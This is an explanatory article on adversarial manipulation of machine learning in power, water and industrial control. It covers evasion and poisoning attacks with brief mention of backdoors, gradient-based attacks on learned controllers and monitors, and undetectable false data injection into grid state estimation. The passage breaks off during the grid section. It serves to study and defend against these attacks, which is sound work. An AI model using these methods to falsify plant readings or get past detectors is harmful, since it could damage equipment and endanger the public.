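# Adversarial manipulation of machine learning in critical infrastructure, and how well the defences hold

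## Where are learned systems used in power, water and transport?

Adversarial manipulation of machine learning is the deliberate alteration of a model's inputs, or of the data it learned from, so that it gives a wrong output. The best-known examples come from image recognition, where a faint pattern laid over a photograph can change the label a model assigns to it. In power grids, waterworks, railways and roads, a model's output can end up moving a valve or a breaker. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the hardware and software that monitor and run such physical processes, as distinct from a company's office computers.

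An attacker can feed false signals to a learned controller, so that it moves equipment wrongly, or to a learned monitor, so that no alarm sounds. Both attacks require the plant to use a learned model. An attacker who uses AI as a tool, for example to write malicious code, can also target plants with no learned model, including those that run on forty-year-old relay logic. Discussions of AI and infrastructure security often treat these separate problems as one.

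### One loop, from sensor to pump

In a small town's water system, a sensor measures the depth of the water in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly runs one short program to read inputs, apply rules and set outputs. The rule might be to start the pump when the level falls below 1 metre and stop it at 3 metres. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. It changes the water level, which the sensor measures again, completing the control loop.

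The physics fits on one line. If the tank has floor area A and the water stands at height h, then

A × (rate of change of h) = inflow − outflow.

Suppose the tank has an area of 10 square metres and walls 4 metres high, the pump delivers 20 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 10. The level rises by 1 metre an hour with the pump on and falls by 1 metre an hour with it off. Someone then freezes the reading at 2 metres while the pump is running. The PLC receives a number below its stopping point and leaves the pump on. If the water was at 2 metres when the reading froze, the tank starts to overflow two hours later. The PLC has followed its program correctly and the example involves no machine learning, because false readings were already a problem for automatic control long before anyone trained a model on them.

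The supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLC. It collects readings from many PLCs, displays them to an operator, and lets the operator change settings such as the 3-metre stopping point. A database called the historian keeps the readings, often for years. Large chemical plants tend to have a distributed control system (DCS), which combines local control and supervision in one product.

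Learned models can be used at almost any layer of this structure. Engineers number the layers from 0 (sensors and actuators) to 5 (business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, includes a table of established and potential AI uses by layer. It lists small pre-trained models inside some PLCs at level 1, maintenance forecasts from historian data at level 3, and large language models mostly in the business networks.

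### Four jobs for a model, and what an error does in each

A model's job matters more than how high it sits in the control system. Suppose the waterworks buys a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand so the pump can run at night on cheap electricity. A wrong forecast leaves the tank too low at breakfast or wastes money on pumping at noon, but the 1-metre rule in the PLC still starts the pump. Forecasting errors therefore take effect slowly and mostly cost money, unless the operator keeps reserves so small that the plan depends on an accurate forecast.

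A monitor is a model trained on plant data to raise an alarm when readings look abnormal. It does not control equipment, so a missed alarm causes harm only indirectly, by letting another fault or attack continue for longer. False alarms also cause harm, because staff who get one every shift will stop reacting to them or will shut down equipment that was working properly.

A model used as an adviser recommends actions, such as raising the stopping point or starting the second pump, and a person decides whether to take them. The operator can reject a bad recommendation, but this protection is weaker if the operator's screen shows the same false readings the model received, because the bad advice then looks sensible.

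A learned controller gets its rule for turning measurements into actions from data or from trial and error, often through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gets a reward for good results. The controller sends its output straight to the actuator, so an error can put a valve in the wrong position within one control cycle. Only something outside the model can stop the error: fixed limits, interlocks (hard-wired rules that block dangerous combinations) or an operator with an off switch.

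The line between forecasting and control is not sharp. When a model's forecast goes to a program that acts on it without human approval, the model is in effect part of the control system. At least one national grid already uses this arrangement.

### What operators have installed

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, is a fair example of cautious use of machine learning. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its staff use two learned forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Most of the forecast is an average over several models of different types, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. People read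 the results on an internal web page, and nothing in the description suggests that the forecasts control equipment.

In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a learned monitor to catch anomalies in market prices. It was building the monitor because most of these anomalies turned out to come from errors in the data fed to the program that dispatches generators, and the existing rule-based check was so slow that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Those errors were accidental, and deliberate ones would presumably be harder to find. ERCOT also says it has been slow to adopt AI, partly because it is hard to explain what the models do.

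Advisory tools have reached a few European control rooms. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, built a tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to reconfigure substations so that power flows around an overloaded line. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version covering nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt network. On the evening before each operating day, the tool takes about an hour to produce some 20 to 30 switching plans, and the operator picks one or none. It runs fast load-flow calculations and then searches for the best-scoring path through the day's possible configurations. Although the paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords, this method is not trained on data. Attacks that exploit the quirks of a trained model would therefore not work on it, but falsified grid data or power forecasts would still spoil the plans.

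A Delft master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, reports that the first machine-learning tools in control rooms still only assist the human operator, with recommendations passing one way, from tool to human. NESO, the British system operator, reviewed network-switching software and found that a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of adding machine learning to it.

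Switzerland has gone further by automating purchases of "control energy", which its grid operator, Swissgrid, buys at short notice to keep generation and consumption equal at every moment. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company article of February 2026, that the tool, called the Optimizer, began as a decision aid that operators mistrusted and hardly used. Swissgrid at one point brought in interns to raise its usage. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot that predicts the coming shortfall or surplus, selects the cheapest offers and activates them with no human step in between. Operators regularly check the results afterwards. According to Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the harder part of the decision is choosing between a manually ordered reserve, which Swissgrid prefers to use first, and a faster automatic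 one, which it saves for critical situations.

The forecast is probably the learned part of the Optimizer, since choosing the cheapest adequate offer is ordinary optimisation. If so, the Optimizer is a case of the forecaster-turned-controller described above, and a false input that shifts the forecast would also shift how much power the operator buys. The evidence for how well it works comes from the operator itself, and neither account gives a figure for money saved or errors made. Swissgrid still describes what it has run so far as a pilot application.

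The best-documented learned controller in heavy industry runs a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, not a utility. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had never managed two of its valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced with JSR, the plant's owner at the time, that a reinforcement-learning program had run the column for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials, the new name of the JSR unit, had formally adopted the program.

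Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* draws on a talk by an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, to describe how the company introduced the program in stages. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program on it. If they could not explain an action or see its energy benefit, they went back to training. For the next six months, operators entered by hand the recommended settings they accepted. The program then got direct control within rule-based limits, with the existing alarms and interlocks still active and a way for operators to switch it off. Sakura says that it has now run for more than four years with no problems caused by the model, and that steam use in its first full year was about 40% lower than under manual control.

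In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall phone calls during the 35 days from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now see these unexpected moves as a benefit. For security they are a drawback, because operators who are used to surprising but correct actions will find it harder to recognise when an attacker has caused a surprising action.

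All of this comes from interested parties. Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored the Control Global article, and the "world first" claim rests on its own market survey. The deployment itself looks well established, because the customer has repeated it under its own name for years, but no outsider seems to have checked the claimed savings or spotless record. Claims about the newer installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents control the removal of acid gases, call for even more caution. Cook (2025) relays savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

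Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that manufacturers, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security. He may well be right about the direction, but he names no installations, so the article can't be used to count deployments.

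None of the named cases is a waterworks or a road network, so they are not evidence about either, although the same jobs exist in both. A pumping schedule that is timed to use cheap electricity depends on a demand forecast, and an adaptive traffic signal, which retimes its green phases from vehicle counts, is a controller. Whether that controller is *learned* depends on the installation, and as with GridOptions, the label "AI" is not enough to tell. Engineers ran adaptive signals on hand-written rules long before reinforcement learning was practical.

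### The vocabulary of attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model while it is in use, without altering the model. Given a model f and a true input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes f(x + δ) wrong in a way that helps the attacker. The change δ is called an adversarial perturbation. The limit ε represents how large the change can be before it reveals the attack, which in a plant depends partly on physics. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a sulphuric acid tank whose level is tracked by a learned monitor. The attacker alters related readings, such as the flow in or out, until the monitor detects nothing abnormal and the tank overflows. The attacker has to know the maximum level that the tank's instruments can report,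 because a falsified value above it would be an obvious error.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data the operator uses to train or retrain the model. If the waterworks refitted its monitor every month on the previous month's readings, an attacker who shifted the recorded level by a centimetre a week might eventually get it to accept a badly wrong level as normal. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that causes errors only under particular conditions. The second kind includes backdoors, where the model behaves well in every test until a signal chosen by the attacker appears.

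The other main distinction between attacks is how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including all its internal numbers, and can calculate which small change to the input moves the output furthest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs or work on a substitute. The attacker can make a substitute by querying the real model many times and training a copy on its answers, which is called extraction, or by training a similar model on similar data. Either substitute can be enough, because an input designed to fool one model often fools another that learned the same task, even when the two differ internally. This effect is called transfer, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives it a separate heading alongside white-box and black-box attacks in its taxonomy.

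How seriously to take white-box results is disputed. Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their survey of attack research because they consider them less feasible and less realistic in real plants, but include them when reviewing defences. There is a case for treating the two differently. The public cannot query a model behind a plant's network or download its files, so a 95% success rate for a white-box attack would be little evidence of how likely the attack is. White-box attacks are much more useful for testing defences, because if no change of a given size succeeds for an attacker who knows everything, none will succeed for an attacker who knows less. Details of a model can also leak through ordinary routes, since a vendor may sell the same model to fifty plants and employees leave.

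### Where an attacker can change the input, and with what access

| Place | What the attacker alters | Access required | What receives the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's surroundings | The physical quantity near the sensor, such as the warmth beside a thermometer | Physical proximity, but no password | PLC, SCADA and every model that uses the reading |
| The sensor | The device's calibration or its output | Hands on the device, or its maintenance connection | PLC, SCADA and every model that uses the reading |
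| The network | Messages between sensor, PLC and SCADA | A foothold in the plant network, and knowledge of what the messages mean | Only the equipment beyond the altered link |
| The data store | Past readings in the historian | An account on the historian, or on a server that feeds it | Forecasters, monitors and reports that use past data |
| The training set | The examples behind the next version of the model | Access at the supplier or the data team, or long control of live readings | Nothing at first, then every decision of the retrained model |

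The last column of the table matters because an attack's effect depends on where the attacker falsifies the data. If the attacker falsifies the tank's level on the link between the PLC and SCADA, the operator and any monitor attached to SCADA receive a wrong number, but the PLC still has the right one and stops the pump at 3 metres. The attack can therefore fool a learned monitor completely without making the tank overflow. If the attacker falsifies the level at the sensor, the PLC also receives the wrong number and can let the tank overflow.

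Tampering with a sensor's surroundings requires the least computer access but gives an attacker the least control, because it usually affects only one instrument and readings from others may contradict it. An attacker with access to the network can alter many readings together so that they agree. This access is harder to get, but Wang and colleagues say it has become easier because plants increasingly connect their OT networks to office networks and many older devices lack strong security. Kim and colleagues also cite off-the-shelf components and outside connections.

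Someone who has broken into the plant network deeply enough to rewrite sensor messages may often be able to send commands too, and then has no need to fool a model in order to start a pump. Manipulating a model makes sense for an attacker who can reach the readings but not the commands, as with tampering beside a roadside detector or in a cloud database, or for one who can send commands and wants to do so without setting off the monitor. In any experiment in this field, the access given to the attacker therefore matters as much as the success rate.

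Data stores may be the entry point that operators have thought about least. ERCOT notes that a new application can draw on data that nobody previously treated as sensitive, and that the data's protection may need revising once critical operating decisions depend on it. Weather feeds and archived meter readings are plausible examples. An attacker can also corrupt training data without breaking into the store that holds it, if the plant automatically retrains its model on recent readings and the attacker can falsify a live sensor for long enough.

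## How does a false reading make a learned controller misbehave?

A false reading changes a learned controller's action, and that action changes the plant, so the next true reading comes from a plant that is already in a worse state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the way the effects of perturbations compound as a basic difference between reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples. When a model labels photographs, for example, a wrong label on one has no effect on the next.

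### A 5-centimetre error in a tank

The waterworks pump described earlier was either on or off. Suppose instead that a controller adjusts the flow at every time step, in proportion to how far the level is from its set point. Let x(t) be the true deviation in centimetres, u(t) the correction and d(t) the error in the sensor. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k(x(t) + d(t)).

The number k, called the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Putting the two equations together gives

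x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) − k d(t).

With an accurate sensor, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so the level returns to the set point for any k between 0 and 2. The attacker in this example can shift the reading by up to 5 cm in either direction.

With k = 0.5, the attacker does best by holding the error constant. The level then settles where x + d = 0, which is 5 cm from the set point. The controller and the operator's display both use x + d, so the controller makes no further correction and the display reads exactly the set point, giving the operator no sign of the error.

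With k = 1.8 the loop is still stable, and an engineer testing it with a good sensor would see the level overshoot and then settle. A constant sensor error of 5 cm still ends in a deviation of 5 cm. But if the error changes sign at every step, the level is off by 9 cm after one step, 16 cm after two and 22 cm after three, and the deviation approaches 45 cm, nine times the sensor error. It grows because the attacker exaggerates the existing deviation, which makes the controller overcorrect, and then exaggerates the resulting overshoot at the next step.

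In general, the largest lasting deviation is k / (1 − |1 − k|) times the largest sensor error. This factor is 1 for every gain k up to 1, then rises to 9 at k = 1.8 and 19 at k = 1.9.

The larger attack is easy to see, because the displayed level swings by 50 cm in each direction unless the attacker falsifies the display too. It also needs a very powerful pump, because the controller's corrections eventually reach 90 cm per step. If the equipment could move the level by only 20 cm per step, the deviation would never reach 14 cm.

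### Steepness that nobody chose

An engineer who sets k can work out the danger from the formula, but a neural network has no single k. It turns all the readings into an action through thousands of fitted numbers. The nearest thing to a gain is its local slope, which is how much the action changes when a reading changes slightly. The slope might be 0.5 at the tank's usual levels and far higher at levels it rarely reaches. Training corrects the network only at the states that occur in training. Where those data were sparse, little limits the slope, so it can be steep without anyone having chosen it.

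Reinforcement learning tends to produce little data on bad states, because a controller spends more of its time in good states as it improves. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that simulated walkers trained in the conventional way learned a repeating stride but could not recover from any push. The paper also used linear controllers, whose slope is the same everywhere, so narrow experience may explain this failure better than steepness does. In an attack, a false reading can move the plant into states where the controller is untrained and its response may also be steep.

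A controller that scores well in training can still misbehave after a false reading. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined controllers trained with three algorithms, all of which did well on simulated movement tasks. It measured the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two almost identical starting states drift apart over time. Some of the controllers made the system chaotic, so a trivial difference at the start led to a very different path later. For the more complex tasks, the paper concludes that stability cannot be guaranteed after even one inaccurate observation. Chaos does not always mean failure, since a simulated walker that ends up on a different stride may still be walking. A different path is more likely to be a problem in a plant that is supposed to hold a fixed level or pressure.

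There is also some direct evidence that steepness matters. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) copied trained controllers into networks with a built-in limit on slope, using 50,000 recorded states and actions from four simple control tasks. Under attack, the copies' rewards fell much more slowly than the originals', especially when the perturbations were large.

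### Searching for the worst false reading

With one sensor, the attacker of the tank only has to choose a sign. A learned controller may take in dozens of readings, and an attacker has to decide how to shift each of them. This is an optimisation problem. Let J(x) measure how bad the model's output is when it receives the readings x, for example how far its action is from the one it would have taken on true readings. The attacker looks for the change δ that

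maximises J(x + δ), with no single reading changed by more than ε.

Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the two standard ways of solving this to research on image classifiers in the 2010s. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, treats the model as if it were a straight line near x:

δ = ε × sign(∇J(x)).

The gradient ∇J(x) lists how fast J rises with each reading. The method calculates this gradient once, then pushes every reading by the full ε in its harmful direction. Small pushes can have a large effect because they add up. If 100 readings carry equal weight, 100 coordinated pushes have 100 times the effect of one. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel, so together they typically have about 10 times the effect of one.

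A network is not really a straight line, so one big step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, from Madry and colleagues, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(j+1) = Π[x(j) + η × sign(∇J(x(j)))].

Here η is the step size, and Π moves any reading that has gone too far back to within ε of its true value. (The formula climbs J. The name comes from the equivalent problem of descending −J.)

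Neither formula accounts for how a plant's readings depend on each other. A tank level that rises while more water is leaving than entering would reveal the attack, however small the change. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) include such relations by looking for the smallest δ that changes the model's output while the altered readings still satisfy a set of conditions g(x + δ) ≤ b, which can encode physical rules. They worked on classifiers, but an attack on a controller that respects only ε may likewise be impossible to carry out unnoticed if the plant cross-checks its sensors.

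Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule a learned controller uses to pick its actions. The researchers used three algorithms to train policies to play four Atari video games from screen images, then attacked every frame. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store, so an attacker couldn't produce it by altering the scene in front of a camera and would have to alter the numbers after the image had been converted for the network. The result is strong evidence that the policies were fragile, but it does little to show that this particular attack is practical.

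Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a separately trained policy to test whether the attacks would transfer. These attacks were weaker, especially when the substitute policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still cut the score significantly in most games. An attacker with a decent simulator of the process might therefore not need to steal the controller.

### Attacking a sequence of decisions

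An attacker of a classifier wants a wrong label. An attacker of a controller wants a bad outcome, and many wrong actions do not lead to one. In the game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way makes no difference while the ball is at the far side of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore added a second choice to the problem. At each time step t, the attacker sets a switch b(t) to 0 or 1, and the controller receives

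s(t) + b(t) δ(t).

The attacker tries to minimise the total reward while attacking at no more than a fixed number of time steps. The exact problem is too hard to solve, because the number of possible schedules doubles with every time step. Lin and colleagues instead attacked only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst, reasoning that the choice matters at those moments. On average across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. For a plant, the number of suspicious readings is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

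They also tried to lead the policy to a state chosen in advance. A separate model predicted future screens, a planner worked out a series of actions leading to the target, and perturbations made the policy take those actions one at a time. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate. Many industrial processes are slower and more predictable than an arcade game, which would presumably help an attacker who had a good model of the process.

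Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a general theory. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system in state s receives an action, pays out a reward R and moves to a new state s′. In their state-adversarial version, the attacker replaces s with a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within ε of the true ones. The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the system moves from the true s. If V(s) is the total future reward under the worst possible attack, then

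V(s) = the minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [R + γV(s′)].

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because V appears on both sides, the equation includes both the harm done now and the later opportunities for harm that the new state will offer the attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated calculation converges on the right answer. An attacker can also treat the search as a reinforcement-learning problem, with the controller's loss as the reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) develops this approach.

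Defending is harder than attacking in this theory. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker swaps the observations. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because its actions don't depend on the observations. They also prove that a single best policy may not exist, since protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another.

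Another of their theorems connects the theory with steepness. The reward lost to the worst attack is at most

α × the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false state can cause.

The total reward a policy loses to false readings is at most a constant, α, times the shift those readings cause in its action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in α and corrected it to 2 × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000, although no two policies could differ by more than 200 in total reward. The bound is therefore useful only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than 1%. It gives designers a reason to prefer policies that barely change their actions when readings change slightly, but it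 is a weak guarantee.

### How much reward an attack costs

Most experiments use simulated walking robots, which are rewarded mainly for moving forward. Zhang and colleagues attacked policies that had not been trained to resist attacks, and compared the damage with that from random errors of the same maximum size. These size limits apply to rescaled readings, so they have no direct equivalent in degrees or metres.

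| Machine | Limit ε | Reward, no attack | Reward, random errors | Reward, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

The attack caused a loss of between 77% and 83%, while random noise caused a loss of at most 8%. An engineer who had tested these policies only with random noise could have called them robust.

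The newest figures of this kind come from Andam and colleagues, who trained policies with eight methods meant to resist such attacks. They tested each policy against 2,328 attackers trained to do damage, and reported the policy from each method that best withstood them.

| Machine | Limit ε | Most robust of eight, no attack → worst attack | Least robust of eight, no attack → worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
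| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 5,666 → −89 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 3,317 → 596 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,585 → 4,644 | 6,403 → 185 |

On Walker2d, the policy with the highest reward in normal running had the lowest reward under attack. On Hopper, even the most robust policy lost 43% of its reward. The study didn't include an ordinary policy for comparison, so it can't show how much the special training helped (a later section covers hardening), but it does show that this kind of weakness still existed in 2026.

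An attack can also make a controller less safe while its reward rises. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attacked controllers for simulated cars and drones that had been trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour, without access to the controllers' internals. It tracked a safety cost that grows with each violation. On a task where a drone flies along a course, the cost was zero without an attack. As the permitted perturbation grew, the cost rose from 9 to 256, while the task reward rose from 829 to 964. A plant manager who watched only throughput or energy savings could likewise see those figures improve while an attack pushed the plant past a safety limit. However, in 3 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size, at least one random method did as well as the attack or better.

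The same paper shows that a lower total safety cost does not necessarily mean a milder attack. On a task where the drone flies in a circle, the total for a run fell once the perturbations became large enough, because up to 94% of runs ended early, leaving less time for violations to add up.

Larger perturbations do not always do more harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a HalfCheetah whose joints were controlled by several learned agents. Raising the perturbation limit ε above 0.04 made no consistent difference. The number of agents receiving false readings mattered more. This is relevant to plants where several agents share control, such as the Fadhili gas plant.

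Some newer controllers plan ahead with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what each action would do. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack on the first stage, which compresses the readings into an internal summary of the current state. The attack alters the readings so that this summary shifts towards that of a different state. Even a planner that works perfectly may then produce a bad plan, because it starts from the wrong state.

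Of these experiments, the one on wind farms comes closest to infrastructure. A turbine slows the wind behind it, so a central controller can sometimes raise total output by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind to steer its wake past the next one. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two turbines under a learned controller and trained an attacker to falsify their readings. The attacker could shift the readings for wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, wind direction by up to 10 degrees, turbine angle by up to 20 degrees and power by up to half a megawatt. It could change each error by at most a tenth of its limit every 10 seconds.

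Although the controller had trained with random sensor errors up to the same limits, in the worst case the farm produced 39% less power than if the turbines had simply faced the wind. In one run the attacker made the rear turbine appear to produce no power, and the controller ordered angles so extreme that Quick and colleagues think they would probably break a real machine. The perturbations were large relative to the true wind speed, which was only 6 to 7 metres per second. The simulation also left out turbulence, and Quick and colleagues warn that training again from a different random start would almost certainly change the numbers. The 39% is best read as an example of what can happen rather than an estimate for real wind farms.

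### Do ordinary controllers fail in the same way?

Both tank examples show that false readings can defeat a controller that contains no machine learning. A constant error would shift the level by the same amount under any controller, learned or not, that holds its reading at the set point. This is a serious objection to blaming the problem on AI, and much of it is right.

Some conventional designs are also less robust than their reputation suggests. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares reinforcement learning with two classical methods of optimal control. Classical controllers have provable safety margins when they can measure the full state of the system, but those margins are no longer assured when the measurements are noisy and partial, and control engineers developed extra techniques to restore them. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers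 Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) compared a reinforcement-learning controller with an H-infinity controller, a conventional type designed for the worst disturbance, in balancing a pole on a cart. Both performed worse as the task became harder and when camera images replaced exact positions. Part of the difficulty came from the task itself, so no choice of controller could remove it.

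Learned controllers sometimes outperform conventional ones. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), an autopilot trained against an adversary strayed at most 8 metres from its path on average, compared with 12 metres for a conventional one. But the adversary changed how the simulated aircraft behaved, not its readings, so the result is little evidence of how the autopilot would handle false readings.

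Quick and colleagues also put a conventional controller, which calculates the best turbine angles from a physical model of the wakes, under the same kind of sensor attack. Several of the attackers brought its output down to roughly that of turbines that simply face the wind, but none could push it far below that, whereas the learned controller lost 39%. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, because the false wind direction reached only the calculation of the offset, and the turbines then applied that offset relative to the true direction. Quick and colleagues defend this as realistic because real turbines have limits that prevent extreme misalignment. If so, the same limits would presumably have protected the learned controller too, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of such limits than about learning.

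Learning does make the weakness harder to find in advance. For the tank, one line of algebra gives the worst deviation that any sequence of errors can cause. A network's slope varies from state to state, so a test at one operating point is a poor guide to another. Random testing will almost never produce the coordinated errors that do the most damage, but an attacker with the model, or a good enough copy, can use a gradient to search for them.

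A learned controller can also fail in conditions that are merely unfamiliar. *Deep reinforcement learning of airfoil pitch control in a highly disturbed environment* (2024) trained policies to steady a wing section in either smooth or sudden gusts, then tested them on the other kind. One policy became unstable. According to the paper, a nonlinear learned controller is not guaranteed to generalise the way robust linear controllers do. Ten further policies trained on both kinds of gust did slightly worse on each kind than policies trained only on that kind, but their worst results were considerably better than those of a policy facing the kind it had not trained on.

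## What happens when power grid data are falsified?

The attackers in the previous section could shift each reading as they liked, up to a limit. They have less freedom in a power grid, because its readings are physically related. Power that enters one end of a line comes out at the other, minus small losses, so a false reading stands out if it doesn't match those from nearby meters. Grid engineers were using such mismatches to find broken meters by 1970, long before attacks were a concern.

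A program called a state estimator checks the power flows and other quantities that meters report to the control centre. It treats the grid as a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers meet, and calculates the condition of the grid that best fits the readings. Operators use the result to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed, and whether to change anything in advance. State estimation involves no machine learning, so an attack on it does not need a learned model. It is relevant here because learned models can take the estimate as input, and because researchers now train detectors to find the attacks that the estimator misses.

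### False data that pass the check

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past the estimator's check. (They had published a shorter version in 2009.) In the simplest model of a grid, the readings are

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of readings, x is the true state of the grid and e is the meters' ordinary errors. The matrix H records which buses each line connects and how easily it carries power. The grid has more readings than unknowns, so the estimator finds the state x̂ whose predicted readings Hx̂ come closest to z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, the estimator reports bad data.

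Now suppose the attacker picks any false shift c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the grid had been in state x + c. The estimator therefore returns x̂ + c, and the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual has not changed, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Liu and colleagues found that all the existing methods for detecting bad data in this model shared this weakness, because they relied on the size of the residual.

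A grid with three buses is enough to see this. In the simple model, the state is the voltage angle at each bus, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. The flow on a line is the difference between the angles at its two ends, multiplied by the line's susceptance. Let a line of susceptance 10 join each pair of buses, and let bus 1 be the reference, with an angle of 0. The flows are then

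line 1–2: 10 × (0 − θ2)
line 1–3: 10 × (0 − θ3)
line 2–3: 10 × (θ2 − θ3).

The flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the flow on line 1–3. Suppose the true angles are −0.10 at bus 2 and −0.08 at bus 3. The flows below are "per unit", meaning multiples of a base such as 100 megawatts.

| Readings | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Flow 1–2 + flow 2–3 − flow 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
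| Attacker shifts the angle at bus 2 by 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Attacker changes only the reading for line 1–2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The shift at bus 2 changes the three readings by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and they remain consistent. Changing only the line 1–2 reading leaves a mismatch of 0.1. If each meter is typically wrong by 0.01, these errors would typically produce a mismatch of about 0.017, so the estimator would raise an alarm. But it could not identify the meter at fault, because the best fit spreads the error equally over the three lines.

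If each line can safely carry 0.95, line 1–2 is overloaded. After the coordinated attack, the control room operators see a flow of 0.9 and have no reason to act.

### What the attacker must know and reach

The attack is harder than it appears from the table, because control centres usually also measure the power entering or leaving each bus. In the example, the attacker would also have to change those readings by 0.2 at bus 2 and by 0.1 at each of the other buses, and so would have to falsify five of the six meter readings.

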